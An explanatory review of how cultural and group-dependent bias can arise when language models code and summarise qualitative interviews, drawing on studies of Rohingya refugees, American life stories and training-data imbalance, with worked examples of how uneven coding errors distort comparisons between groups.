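# Cultural bias when language models analyse qualitative data from non-English and Global South settings

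## How qualitative data are analysed and where language models come in

Qualitative data are people's own words and other non-numerical material, such as interviews, group discussions and open-ended survey answers. Researchers in public health, economics and other social sciences collect them to learn how people understand their situation and why they act as they do. To analyse the data, a researcher reads them closely, labels passages by meaning and uses the labels to build an account of the whole. Researchers long did this by hand, but since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, many have used a large language model (LLM) for part of the work. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word and then tuned to follow instructions.

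Most of that training text is in English, and much of it comes from rich countries, whereas many interviews in global health and development research are conducted in other languages and in poorer countries. This difference raises the worry about "cultural bias", which is that a model will favour widely held interpretations of what people said and lose those specific to a particular place. The term covers several different problems, which are easier to tell apart after following an interview from recording to report.

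### One passage, from recording to report

Suppose a researcher in rural Zimbabwe asks a young mother why she stopped taking her baby to the clinic. She answers in Shona. The example is invented, but in English her answer might run:

> The bus costs two dollars. And my husband's mother said we should wait until he comes home. I was thinking too much.

A typist or a speech-recognition program first transcribes the recording, and either may leave out the long pause before the mother-in-law comes up. The transcript is then translated. The verb the woman used, *kufungisisa*, literally means "to think too much", but Shona speakers also use it for a recognised form of distress, close to what a psychiatrist might call anxiety or depression. An English reader could easily take the literal translation to mean ordinary worry.

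Next the analyst codes the transcript. A code is a label for what a passage means, and a codebook lists and defines the codes. Some passages are easy to code. *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a patient who gets short of breath on short walks and is anxious about leaving the house. The codes are activity limitation, dyspnoea (breathlessness) and anxiety, and few analysts would disagree with them. The Zimbabwean mother's first sentence is just as easy, and its code is transport cost. Her second is harder because "Wait until he comes home" could be an order, advice, or an offer to share the burden of deciding.

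How the analyst handles that depends on the approach. In deductive coding, she applies a codebook fixed in advance, perhaps a standard list of barriers to health care, and has to choose the nearest entry. In inductive coding, she draws the codes from the data and might create one called "elder advises waiting". Reflexive thematic analysis treats the researcher's own position as part of the analysis. A Zimbabwean daughter-in-law and a visiting economist may read the sentence differently, each for good reasons, and on this view it makes no sense to score either reading as accurate.

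After forty such interviews, the analyst looks for themes, which are patterns of meaning built from many coded passages. Here, one theme might be that the household rather than the mother decides about care. Finally, she picks quotations to illustrate each theme in the report. Her choice affects what readers remember, so if she quotes the sentence about the bus, they will remember the fare.

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out the most widely used version of this procedure in six steps: getting to know the data, coding, searching for themes, reviewing them, defining and naming them, and writing up. Many researchers still follow it without a model. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026), for example, reports interviews with American and Dutch physicians about language models, with the transcripts coded by hand in a spreadsheet. The paper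 describes its analysis as reflexive but keeps to the explicit content of what the physicians said, so the label can be looser in practice than in the textbooks.

### What the model does

A model can carry out any of these stages. *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example from a study of how software engineers learn to deal with people. The researchers read and organised the interview excerpts themselves. They then gave GPT-4 a prompt that covered the research context, the source of the data, the coding task, the qualities of a good code and the format of the answer. For the excerpt "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine", the model returned the code "Recognition of false empathy" with a short justification. The researchers reviewed every code, merged duplicates, reworded vague labels and removed codes that oversimplified a complicated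 experience. The model then grouped the remaining codes into candidate themes, one of which was learning by contrast with negative role models. The researchers checked whether the codes in each group shared a meaning or only looked alike.

Other studies divide the automated analysis into smaller steps. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first coded each answer, then merged the codes into a draft codebook of 16, then proposed themes. The team raised the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, from 0.2 for coding to 0.6 for themes. They ran the last step several times to get alternative groupings, and people chose among them.

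A model can also translate and analyse answers in one step. For *A multinational cross-sectional survey on the use of AI-based voice assistance systems* (2026), a researcher gave GPT-5 all the answers to each open question in one batch, in their original languages, and the model translated and analysed them in a single run. A mistranslation can then directly affect the results. In *AI in qualitative research* (2025), the International Food Policy Research Institute describes another approach, in which models code survey answers in the respondents' native languages.

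Researchers access the models in a few ways. The simplest is pasting a transcript and a request into a chat window. A programming interface (API) lets a script send thousands of passages to the model, each with the same instruction and known settings. The established programs for qualitative analysis, NVivo, ATLAS.ti and MAXQDA, now include AI functions. A few teams run a model on their own computers so that they don't have to send confidential interviews elsewhere. These choices affect what a reader can later check, and many researchers do not report them. In *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, Kempny, Frings and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 studies and found that 34 did not state how the researchers had accessed the model and 56 gave no settings.

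### A case from Ibadan

Frost, Reed and colleagues (2026) dropped formal coding altogether in *Economic insecurity, access to menstrual materials, and sexual coercion*, a study in Ibadan, south-western Nigeria. They wanted to know how schoolgirls in low-income communities get menstrual pads, and whether needing money for them makes girls dependent on boyfriends. In October 2024, locally trained staff interviewed 38 girls from eight schools, in English or Yoruba, for about an hour each. Local team members transcribed the recordings by hand and translated them into English.

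The researchers read all the transcripts and then loaded them, with identifying details removed, into QInsights, a commercial program that runs on language models. Frost and colleagues do not name the model. The software proposed preliminary themes. For each theme, the team asked it what the girls had in common, where they differed and what motives might lie behind a view. They checked its output against one another's readings, earlier research and their theoretical framework, and kept, reworked or discarded it. They call this conversational analysis, which is different from conversation analysis, the linguists' study of how people take turns in talk.

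Mothers supplied most of the girls' pads, or the money for them. Several girls bought pads with money from a boyfriend, usually without telling him what it was for, and some described pressure to have sex in return.

Frost and colleagues suggest that the dialogue brought out connections that ordinary coding might have missed. They may be right, but they report no parallel analysis by hand to test this against. A dialogue also leaves a trail of questions and answers, which is harder to audit than coded transcripts. With coded transcripts, a second researcher can pull up every passage under "money from boyfriend" and look for the ones that do not fit. However, the team knew the transcripts before using the software, asked it explicitly for differences between girls, and included researchers from the University of Ibadan. They list training-data bias and a poor grasp of cultural nuance among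 the tool's limits. The analysis of the interviews held in Yoruba was also limited at an earlier stage, because the software received them only in English, and questioning it could not fix that.

### How common this is, and where

Kempny and colleagues searched five databases for English-language journal articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. Of the 75 studies they included, 43 used a model to help with coding and 41 used one to identify themes. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 93% of the studies. A second review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, 2026), covers health research up to December 2025. It includes 42 studies, 12 published in 2024 and 30 in 2025. ChatGPT accounted for 37 of the 59 model uses (62.7%), and Meta's Llama was second with six. The two percentages do not conflict, because Kempny and colleagues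 counted studies and Gierbolini-Rivera counted uses, and one study may use several models.

Neither figure measures what share of qualitative researchers work this way. Many of the studies are trials of the method, with 45 of the 75 comparing a model's output to human coding.

The studies are unevenly spread across countries. By author affiliation, 26 of the 75 came from the United States and nine from the United Kingdom. Four list an African country (Morocco, Zambia and, twice, South Africa), one lists Brazil, and none lists a country in South Asia. Affiliation is an imperfect guide to where the data were collected, because a team in California can interview women in Uganda. The language of the interviews would be more informative, but Kempny and colleagues did not count studies that way. They do name non-English settings as a gap in the evidence, but they searched only for articles in English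 and so will have missed some relevant work.

The reviews also lag behind practice. Most of the models they cover are versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which much stronger systems have since replaced. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a flagship publication on lower-income economies, discloses that its team used several Claude models (including Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8), GPT-5 mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat to code and label unstructured data. The Geneva Learning Foundation runs courses in which thousands of health workers, most of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America, write about their own practice. In *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sadki (2026) describes the open-source software the foundation built to analyse those texts with generative AI.

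By far the largest project comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. After trying the approach on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic invited all Claude users to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports on 80,508 interviews in 70 languages, with people from 159 countries, held during one week in December 2025. Claude asked the questions, sorted the answers into categories and picked out representative quotations, which staff then checked for identifying details. About 23,000 respondents lived in North America and about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa.

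One result from that project shows how a category can hide local meaning. Claude assigned each person's main wish to one of nine categories, and "financial independence" was more common in East Asia (15%) than anywhere else. When the researchers went back to the quotations, they found that people there often tied money to family duty; one Korean user wanted it for their parents' retirement. The category's name doesn't suggest this link, so the researchers would have missed it if they had looked only at the categories.

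### Four things that "cultural bias" can mean

1. Group-dependent error is coding error whose rate or direction differs with the speaker's characteristics, such as refugee status or gender. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found errors of this sort when models annotated interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh.
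2. A model may be pulled towards a dominant interpretation, meaning the reading most common either in its training text or among the speakers in a dataset. It might code the Zimbabwean mother's second sentence as "lack of autonomy", a familiar phrase in English-language writing on women's health, when she meant that her mother-in-law was helping her.
3. Local meaning, what an expression or account means to the community it comes from, can drop out without any code being wrong. In *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (2026), a model's codes for Ugandan women's accounts of obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury, closely matched the human ones, yet its analyses reduced the women's stories to an impersonal summary.
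4. Authority to interpret can end up in the wrong hands. If a team abroad approves a model's reading of the Zimbabwean interviews without consulting anyone who lives as those mothers do, the people described have had no say in what their words mean, even if every code is defensible.

These problems call for different evidence. To detect group-dependent error, researchers need a human comparison analysis, meaning human codes or themes against which to judge the model's output. They also need to break the errors down by speaker, because an average agreement score will not reveal differences between groups. Agreement with human coders cannot settle whether a reading is merely the dominant one, because the coders may share it. The question of authority is separate from accuracy, which is why some reflexive researchers reject AI analysis however well it performs.

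### Non-English, minority and Global South

Some of the evidence on these problems comes from Japan, which is not in the Global South, a loose name for the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Psychologists call the societies they study most WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), and Japan is all of these except Western. It also has an enormous body of written text for models to learn from. Both reviews describe a 2025 study in which a model handled the descriptive themes in Japanese interviews adequately but did worse on the culturally loaded ones. Poverty and a shortage of text therefore cannot fully explain the problem.

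"Non-English", "minority" and "Global South" describe different conditions that are often grouped together. "Non-English" refers to the language of the data, which can cause problems with translation and with how well a model handles that language. "Minority" refers to a group's position relative to others, within a country or a dataset. LGBTQ+ patients in the United States, for example, may speak fluent English but hold views that are rare in the data. "Global South" refers to a place in the world economy, which affects who pays for the research, who owns the software and who can afford it. Gierbolini-Rivera points out that subscriptions and API charges shut out institutions with little money.

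People often meet some of these conditions but not others. A schoolgirl in Ibadan who chose to be interviewed in English was in the Global South but was not a non-English case. Her Yoruba-speaking classmates were a non-English case, but they were not a minority in the sample, which was 95% Yoruba. Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh meet all three conditions, so a study that finds a model failing them cannot by itself show which condition was responsible.

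## Coding errors that depend on who is speaking

When a study compares groups of people, how evenly coding errors are spread across the groups can matter more than how many there are. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which pushes results in no particular direction, from systematic error, which pushes them in a particular direction. Errors that depend on the group are systematic, and they can create a false difference between groups or hide a real one.

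### How uneven errors create a false difference

Two rates describe how well a model applies a code. Sensitivity is the share of the interviews to which the code truly applies that the model labels with it. Specificity is the share of the remaining interviews that the model correctly leaves without the label. If the code truly applies to a share p of the interviews, the model will report:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

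The term before the plus sign is the correct labels, and the term after it is the false positives. Error depends on the group when sensitivity or specificity differs between groups.

In an invented example, a researcher interviews 1,000 refugees and 1,000 of their hosts, and the code "worried about school fees" truly applies to 20% of each group. The model correctly applies the code to 80% of the worried people in each group, but it also wrongly applies it to 5% of the refugees who are not worried and 15% of the hosts who are not.

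| | Refugees | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Truly worried about fees | 200 | 200 |
| Correct labels | 160 | 160 |
| False positives | 40 | 120 |
| Rate the model reports | 20% | 28% |
| Interviews coded correctly | 920 | 840 |

The researcher would conclude that worry about fees is 8 percentage points more common among hosts, when there is no difference. She would not detect this error from the overall score, because the model is right in 1,760 of the 2,000 interviews (88%). The figure for refugees is correct only because the 40 false positives happen to offset the 40 worried refugees the model missed.

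A less accurate model could have given her a more accurate comparison. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, it would be right only 80% of the time and would greatly overestimate worry, at 32%. But the estimate would be 32% for both groups, so she would correctly find no difference between them.

Even errors do have a cost when the groups really differ. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for everyone, subtracting one group's observed rate from the other's gives:

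observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For any model that does better than guessing, the bracket is above 0 and at most 1. Errors that are equally common for all speakers therefore make a real difference between groups look smaller, but they can create or reverse a difference only by chance. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often model-coded data lead to a wrong statistical conclusion. Models missed real effects more often than they found false ones, which fits the formula. The risk of a wrong conclusion was still 31% for the best models tested, and high coding accuracy did not eliminate it.

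Collecting more interviews doesn't correct these errors. With 100 refugees and 100 hosts, chance could easily produce a gap of 8 points, so a careful researcher would make little of it. With 1,000 of each, the same gap would easily pass a significance test, even if coding errors had caused it. *Large Language Model Hacking* reports tests in which 100 human codes prevented more false positives than 100,000 codes from a model.

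Errors that cancel out across the whole sample can still bias a comparison between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets out the algebra for models that simulate research participants, and it applies equally to coding. Let Z be 1 for refugees and 0 for hosts, with equal numbers of each, and let ε be the model's error. Suppose the model scores refugees too high by δ/2 on average and hosts too low by δ/2. The errors average zero, so the overall average looks right, but the estimated gap between the groups shifts by Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z) = (δ/4) / (1/4) = δ, the difference between the two groups' average errors.

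Models also differ in the errors they make. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that choosing a model therefore means choosing an error pattern, and two researchers who code the same interviews with different models may report different gaps.

### The Rohingya interviews

The most direct evidence of this in real interviews comes from Cox's Bazar, a district of Bangladesh where Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live in camps. Ashwin and colleagues used 2,407 open-ended interviews in which refugees and Bangladeshi residents discussed their hopes for their eldest child. In an October 2023 working paper, the source of all the figures below, they tested GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and two forms of Meta's Llama 2. In the journal version, published online in *Sociological Methods & Research* in May 2025, they added Llama 3 and reached the same conclusion, but softened their advice slightly.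 They had written in the 2023 abstract that training a small model on human codes is "probably preferable", and changed this to "may be" preferable in 2025.

Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, and the comparison covers 19 of their codes. The codebook separates ambitions from aspirations, a distinction adapted from the philosopher Agnes Callard. An ambition is concrete, such as wanting a daughter to become a doctor. An aspiration is a less tangible hope, such as wanting her to live with dignity, and it can be religious or secular. Other codes record parents' ability to help, including how much money and information they have and whether they rely on God.

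Each prompt gave the language model one question and answer and one code. It defined the code, gave four examples with reasons, and asked the model to explain its decision before giving a label. In one exchange, a parent said their son was "still in Noorani", an early stage of Islamic schooling, and would later memorise the Quran and teach in a madrasa. All three models applied the code for religious aspirations.

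As an alternative, Ashwin and colleagues trained a separate small model for each code, using iQual, a method they had developed with others. These models have no general knowledge of the world. They turn the text into numbers, for instance by counting words, and learn from the sociologists' decisions which patterns go with a code. The researchers held back 200 interviews to test the models.

Each method's F1 score combines precision (the share of its labels that are right) with recall (the share of the true cases it finds). If a model applies a code to 20 answers, ten of them correctly, and misses ten others that should have it, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Averaged over the 19 codes, F1 was 0.542 for the small models, 0.414 for ChatGPT, 0.290 for the basic Llama 2 and 0.274 for its chat version.

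Most of the codes are rare, and a coder who never used a code that applies to 3% of answers would still be right about that code 97% of the time. ChatGPT therefore looked much better on plain accuracy, scoring 0.909 against 0.969 for the small models.

An average F1 of 0.542 still means many mistakes. Ashwin and colleagues' main argument for the small models is that their mistakes depended less on the characteristics of the family. These characteristics included refugee status, the parent's sex and schooling, the child's age and sex, household income and experience of trauma. For each method, they used an F-test to check whether the characteristics together predicted the errors better than chance. At the 5% level, they predicted ChatGPT's errors for ten of the 19 codes, each Llama 2 model's for eight, and the small models' for one. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 19 tests.

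The language models also applied most codes too often, and some far more than others. In the sociologists' coding, secular aspirations came up about 1.2 times as often as religious ones. In ChatGPT's coding, they came up about 3 times as often, so a reader of its results would greatly underestimate how much these parents cared about religion. This error depends on the code rather than the speaker, but it distorts the picture of the whole population.

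The code for low educational ambitions produced the clearest change in a finding about groups. Refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to express low ambitions according to the human codes, but this difference disappeared with ChatGPT's codes, and the estimate turned slightly negative. ChatGPT's codes also showed significantly more low ambitions for sons than for daughters. The human codes showed no such effect, and a weak effect in the opposite direction appeared when the small models extended those codes to the full set of interviews. A charity relying on ChatGPT's codes might have aimed a school programme at the wrong children.

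### How strong the evidence of bias is

The full regression tables in the 2023 paper make the count of ten failures out of 19 harder to interpret. Besides the family's characteristics, the regressions include each interview's survey round, which has nothing to do with who is speaking. ChatGPT failed the test badly on the code for parents who make extraordinary efforts for their child, yet survey round is the only variable in that regression that is significant on its own.

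Refugee status did not stand out among the characteristics that predicted coding errors. On its own, it predicted ChatGPT's errors for four codes and the small models' errors for three, while the parent's years of schooling predicted ChatGPT's errors for five.

A model can also fail the test for a less worrying reason, which is that it codes poorly for everyone. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% for both groups, and a code truly applies to 10% of refugees and 30% of hosts. The model will apply the code to 17% of refugees and 31% of hosts. It overstates the code by 7 points for refugees and 1 point for hosts, so refugee status predicts its errors even though its error rates are identical for the two groups. The comparison is still wrong, because the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. ChatGPT coded less accurately than the small models, so some of its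 ten failures may have arisen this way. Poor coding in general may also explain why the difference between refugees and hosts in low educational ambitions disappeared.

The result for sons is harder to dismiss, because errors spread evenly across the groups can produce a significant difference where none exists only by chance. Chance is a real possibility for any single result picked from 19 codes, but across all 19, the child's sex predicted ChatGPT's errors for four codes and the small models' errors for one. This is stronger evidence that errors depend on the group than anything the study found about refugee status.

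The comparison also somewhat favoured the small models. The bias tests cover 667 interviews, and only 200 had been held back, so at least 467 came from the set used to build the small models. A model usually makes fewer mistakes on material it was trained on.

"Error" here means disagreement with the sociologists. If they had coded refugees more harshly than hosts, the small models would have learned to do the same and passed the test for bias. Human codes can also be inconsistent. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) examined disagreements between a model and human coders in two datasets, one from Reddit and one about sustainability. The human coders' departures from the codebook's definitions explained 66% of the model's apparent false positives in the Reddit data and 96% in the sustainability data. Nobody has shown that the Rohingya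 codes have this problem, but having a second team independently code a sample of the interviews would help to rule it out.

### Whether culture is the cause

Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the models did badly because their training data contain little about people like these, so the models relied on "pre-conceptions" from elsewhere. That may be right, but the study's design cannot distinguish this explanation from several others.

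The small models' advantage may come from their training, since they learned from hundreds of coded interviews while the language models saw four examples per code. That training would probably have given them an advantage on interviews from the United States too. Training the language models on the same human codes would have been a fairer test of what they lacked.

The four examples in the prompt may themselves have introduced assumptions. For the code about extraordinary efforts, the two positive examples were a parent saving up for a science summer camp and a parent working two jobs to pay for college. Neither is much like life in a refugee camp, so the prompt could have given the model a Western picture of parental effort, regardless of its training. There is no sign that this affected the comparison between groups, because refugee status made no measurable difference to ChatGPT's errors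 on that code. Still, the examples make it hard to attribute bias to the training data alone.

The codebook's vocabulary may also explain the errors. In ordinary English, hoping that a son becomes an engineer is an aspiration, but this codebook calls it an ambition. A model that reverted to ordinary usage would apply the code for secular aspirations too often, as ChatGPT did. It would probably make the same mistake with parents anywhere.

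Translation alone could produce differences between groups. Interviewers spoke to people in Bengali or Rohingya, and the Rohingya interviews were transcribed in Bengali. Ashwin and colleagues used machine translations of the transcripts into English, so the Rohingya interviews had been translated twice and the Bengali ones once. The small models could learn from the human codes which odd English phrases tended to go with which codes, but the language models were given only four fluent, invented examples.

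Some people's answers may also be harder to code. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where language models agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. In Cox's Bazar, answers averaged under 14 words, and the language models saw each exchange without the rest of the interview. If one group gave shorter or vaguer answers, the models would make more errors on that group even without any cultural preconception. Researchers can check this by having two people code the same interviews and seeing whether they also disagree more about one group. However, difficulty can depend partly on culture, since an answer that seems vague to an outsider may be clear to a neighbour.

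The main limitation of Ashwin and colleagues' study is that it had no Western dataset for comparison. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT does badly on Rohingya interviews in particular or on all interviews of this kind. Comparing refugees with hosts does not solve this, because the hosts are Bangladeshis, who are also culturally distant from the societies that dominate the training text. A proper test would ask parents in a rich English-speaking country the same questions, code their answers with the same codebook and prompts, and compare the errors. The study establishes that a model's errors can be related to who is speaking and can change a finding. That is reason enough for researchers to check for such errors before publishing a comparison, but it does not show that the cause is cultural.

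### Evidence from other groups of speakers

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) avoids two of these complications because its interviews took place in English and needed no translation. The study used three small open models to summarise 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans told their life stories as if describing the chapters of a book. The interviews were not public, so they could not have been in the models' training data.

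The researchers first measured how close each summary stayed to the speaker's account. Overlap in wording was similar across groups, but similarity in meaning differed. One Llama model's summaries were closer in meaning to the accounts of white men than to those of Black men and Black women. With Alibaba's Qwen model, summaries of Black men's accounts scored lower on this measure than those of every other group.

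Differences like these might reflect the stories rather than the model. The researchers therefore ran the summaries again with one sentence added, saying, for example, that the speaker was a Black man, so any change had to come from that label. With the label added, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among Black men's core values. One model was more likely to list hard work for white men and less likely to for white women.

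Three psychology researchers (a doctoral student and two undergraduate assistants) also read eight of the interviews and rated the summaries. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black speakers, and gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men than of women. One Black interviewee had described growing up with few positive encounters with white people, and a summary turned this into a "hatred for white people".

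The study used only eight interviews, and its raters agreed only moderately. Subbiah and colleagues say that many of the measured shifts are small and that some of the models may be good enough to use. Summarising is also a different task from applying a fixed codebook. Still, the differences between groups appeared with American speakers and English-language interviews. Group-dependent error therefore does not require distance from the West, which weakens the case for reading the Rohingya result as a problem specific to the Global South.

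*Machine-Assisted Topic Analysis of Large-Scale Health Experience Data* reports a similar pattern in 2,177 free-text answers from Britain about wellbeing during the COVID-19 pandemic. A topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, sorted the answers separately by gender, age and social position. Human analysts and a language model then each interpreted the groupings. The language model broadly reproduced the main differences that the analysts had found, though in vaguer terms. When the researchers swapped the demographic labels, for instance between men and women, the language model's vocabulary, sentiment and emotional tone shifted systematically. Leaving the labels out of the prompt would remove that influence, but not the clues to identity in what people write.

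*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found more reassuring results. It tested whether a model's disagreement with human evaluators varied with the evaluators' demographic group, using three datasets of subjective judgments. None of the 21 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. The largest gap was in one dataset, where the model disagreed with Black evaluators 38% of the time and with evaluators from other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. These results do not prove that the model disagrees with all groups equally often, especially because the correction was so strict. More importantly, the study grouped the people who judged the texts, not the people speaking in them. A model could match every group's judgments equally well and still misread what refugees say.

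### What is known about newer models

The newest model in the Rohingya study, Llama 3, dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have rerun the interviews with a model from 2025 or 2026. In 2023 Ashwin and colleagues suspected that the limitations would continue as models improved. Better models probably make fewer errors of every kind, which would shrink any false gap. In the invented example at the start of this section, cutting the false-positive rates from 5% and 15% to 1% and 3% would reduce the false gap from 8 points to 1.6. Some gap would remain because the false-positive rate for hosts would still be three times the rate for refugees.

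The most relevant recent test, *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), compared 46 models with human coders on 150 answers to a question about unmet needs in a refugee camp. Several models coded about as reliably as experienced people. But to avoid reusing refugees' words without their consent, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the answers in English from outlines, taking the perspective of a refugee and using seven public quotations as a guide to tone. This protects people's privacy, but because the answers have no real speakers, the test cannot show whether errors are related to a speaker's gender, schooling or origin.

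Marston and colleagues also write that no published research had examined coding by language models in displacement settings, but they overlook the Rohingya study. The sociologists' codes for the Rohingya interviews and the prompts already exist. Running a current model on those interviews, and on a comparable set from a rich country, would be a modest project for this field.

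## Why a model tends towards common interpretations

Ashwin and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had carried assumptions from its training text into the Rohingya interviews. Their data could not confirm this, but there is a general argument for expecting it:

1. The text that developers use to train models over-represents some societies.
2. When a passage is ambiguous, a model leans towards the reading that was most common in that text.
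3. Later training and the settings that researchers choose strengthen the lean.

If all of this is true, a model will choose interpretations that are rare in its training text less often than those interpretations are correct. There is good evidence that the training text is lopsided and that later training narrows what models write. It is harder to establish how much this affects a model's interpretation of an interview, because most studies measure something else, usually the values models express in surveys.

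### An illustration with invented numbers

In the invented Zimbabwean interview, the common reading of the mother-in-law's remark is that the family denied the mother a say, while the local reading is that her mother-in-law was offering to share the burden of deciding.

Suppose that 90% of comparable remarks in the training text had the common meaning and 10% had the local one. Suppose also that the mother's exact wording fits the local reading three times better, with a probability of 0.9 if she meant that and 0.3 if she meant the other. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

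P(common reading, given her words) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.36 = 75%

Her words fit the local reading better, but the common one is still three times as likely. A model would give the local reading a quarter of the time if it chose readings in proportion to their probability, and never if it always chose the most likely one.

This formula helps show where the problem lies, although language models do not work through it themselves. If 90% were the right starting figure for mothers in rural Zimbabwe, always choosing the common reading would produce the fewest errors. But the figure comes from text written mostly elsewhere. If the two readings were equally common among these mothers, the mother's words would make the local one 75% likely, and a model that started from 90% would still choose the other reading every time.

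The strongest objection to this argument is that enough context can outweigh the model's initial preference for the common reading. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of that reading, and each independent clue that fits the local reading three times better divides them by three. After one clue they are 3 to 1, after two they are even, and after three they are 3 to 1 in favour of the local reading. A model that has the whole interview, including a passage where the mother speaks warmly of her mother-in-law, could therefore reach the local reading despite its training. In Cox's Bazar, the models had only a single exchange of a few words.

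### Whose text the models learn from

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) compares each language's share of the world's websites with its share of native speakers. Some of the paper's figures are below.

| Language | Share of websites | Native speakers as a share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.7% | 4.69% |
| German | 5.4% | 1.17% |
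| Hindi | 0.04% | 4.32% |
| Swahili | 0.0015% | 0.07% |
| Hausa | 0.0001% | 0.67% |
| Shona | 0.0001% | 0.08% |

Developers seldom publish the exact make-up of their training text, and websites are only a rough guide to it. But OpenAI stated in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that most of the training data, and most of the data used to adjust the model's behaviour, was in English.

Kazemi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 94 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and values, as a citizen of each of 21 countries and in a language of that country. A language's share of websites, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates between countries for GPT-4o, and 72% for the slightly older GPT-4-turbo.

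These correlations are suggestive, but they rest on 21 data points and an odd definition of error. An answer counted as wrong if it missed the national average by at least half of that average. Missing by 1 was therefore wrong where people averaged 2, but missing by 3 was acceptable where they averaged 8. The weaker correlation for GPT-4o is also not entirely an improvement, because its errors for the United States had gone up.

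A language's web presence is also an imperfect guide to how well a model knows the society that speaks it. GPT-4o did better on India and Kenya than the web presence of Hindi and Swahili would predict, and Kazemi and colleagues suggest this is because people there also write in English. A model can learn about Zimbabwe without reading any Shona, but what it learns will depend on who writes about Zimbabwe in English, and rural mothers are unlikely to be among them.

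Rare words are at a further disadvantage because a program called a tokeniser splits text into pieces before a model processes it, keeping frequent words whole and breaking up rare ones. The review *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) describes research on Arabic in which this process left some ordinary words and names poorly represented. The affected words had several meanings, which did not appear often enough in different contexts in the model's training data.

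### From common text to typical answers

Some tests suggest that models often follow their lopsided training text even when a passage calls for something else. Plum and colleagues report on CulturalBench, a set of 1,696 questions about daily life in 45 regions, where models tended to give one familiar answer even if several were right. For example, a model asked which utensils Chinese people usually use might answer only chopsticks, although people also use spoons. On the hardest version, leading models of the time scored about 30% to 60%, while people scored about 92%.

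Another test in the same review, NormAD, is closer to interpretation. Models read about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and judge whether the characters behave acceptably by local standards. They did worse on stories with non-Western settings, and worse when someone broke the norm than when people followed it. Even when given the relevant norm, the best model, Mistral-7B, reached about 82%, compared with about 95% for people. But a general tendency to approve could produce some of this pattern, and Mistral-7B is very small by current standards.

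Models also tend towards typical answers when they write about well-documented cultures. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, had seven models write short texts about everyday life in 19 countries. When one model was prompted in English to write about an American reading a favourite book, the book was *To Kill a Mockingbird* 499 times out of 500. English text about what Americans read is plentiful, so a shortage of data cannot be the reason.

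### How later training narrows the choice

A newly trained "base" model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use preference tuning, in which people compare several answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these judgments are biased towards familiar text. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. The researchers looked for this bias in preference data, using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. On average, the raters found an answer more helpful when a base model gave its wording a higher probability.

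*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what such a bias would do. Suppose that a rater's score equals the true quality of an answer plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Among answers of equal quality, the tuned model's probabilities are then proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to a power:

γ = 1 + α / β

Here β is how strongly training holds the model close to its original behaviour. Any α above 0 makes γ greater than 1, which makes the model favour the already more likely answer even more. With γ = 2, the 3 to 1 odds in the Zimbabwean example become 9 to 1, and the probability of the common reading rises from 75% to 90%.

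The derivation applies fully only where raters see no difference in quality between two readings. Raters who didn't know the family customs in question would probably find both readings plausible and choose the more familiar one, but raters who knew the customs might prefer the local reading strongly enough to choose it despite its unfamiliarity.

Raters can also choose only from the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B's answers leaned so heavily towards "self-expression" values (which include tolerance, gender equality and political participation) that they skewed the recorded human preferences in the same direction.

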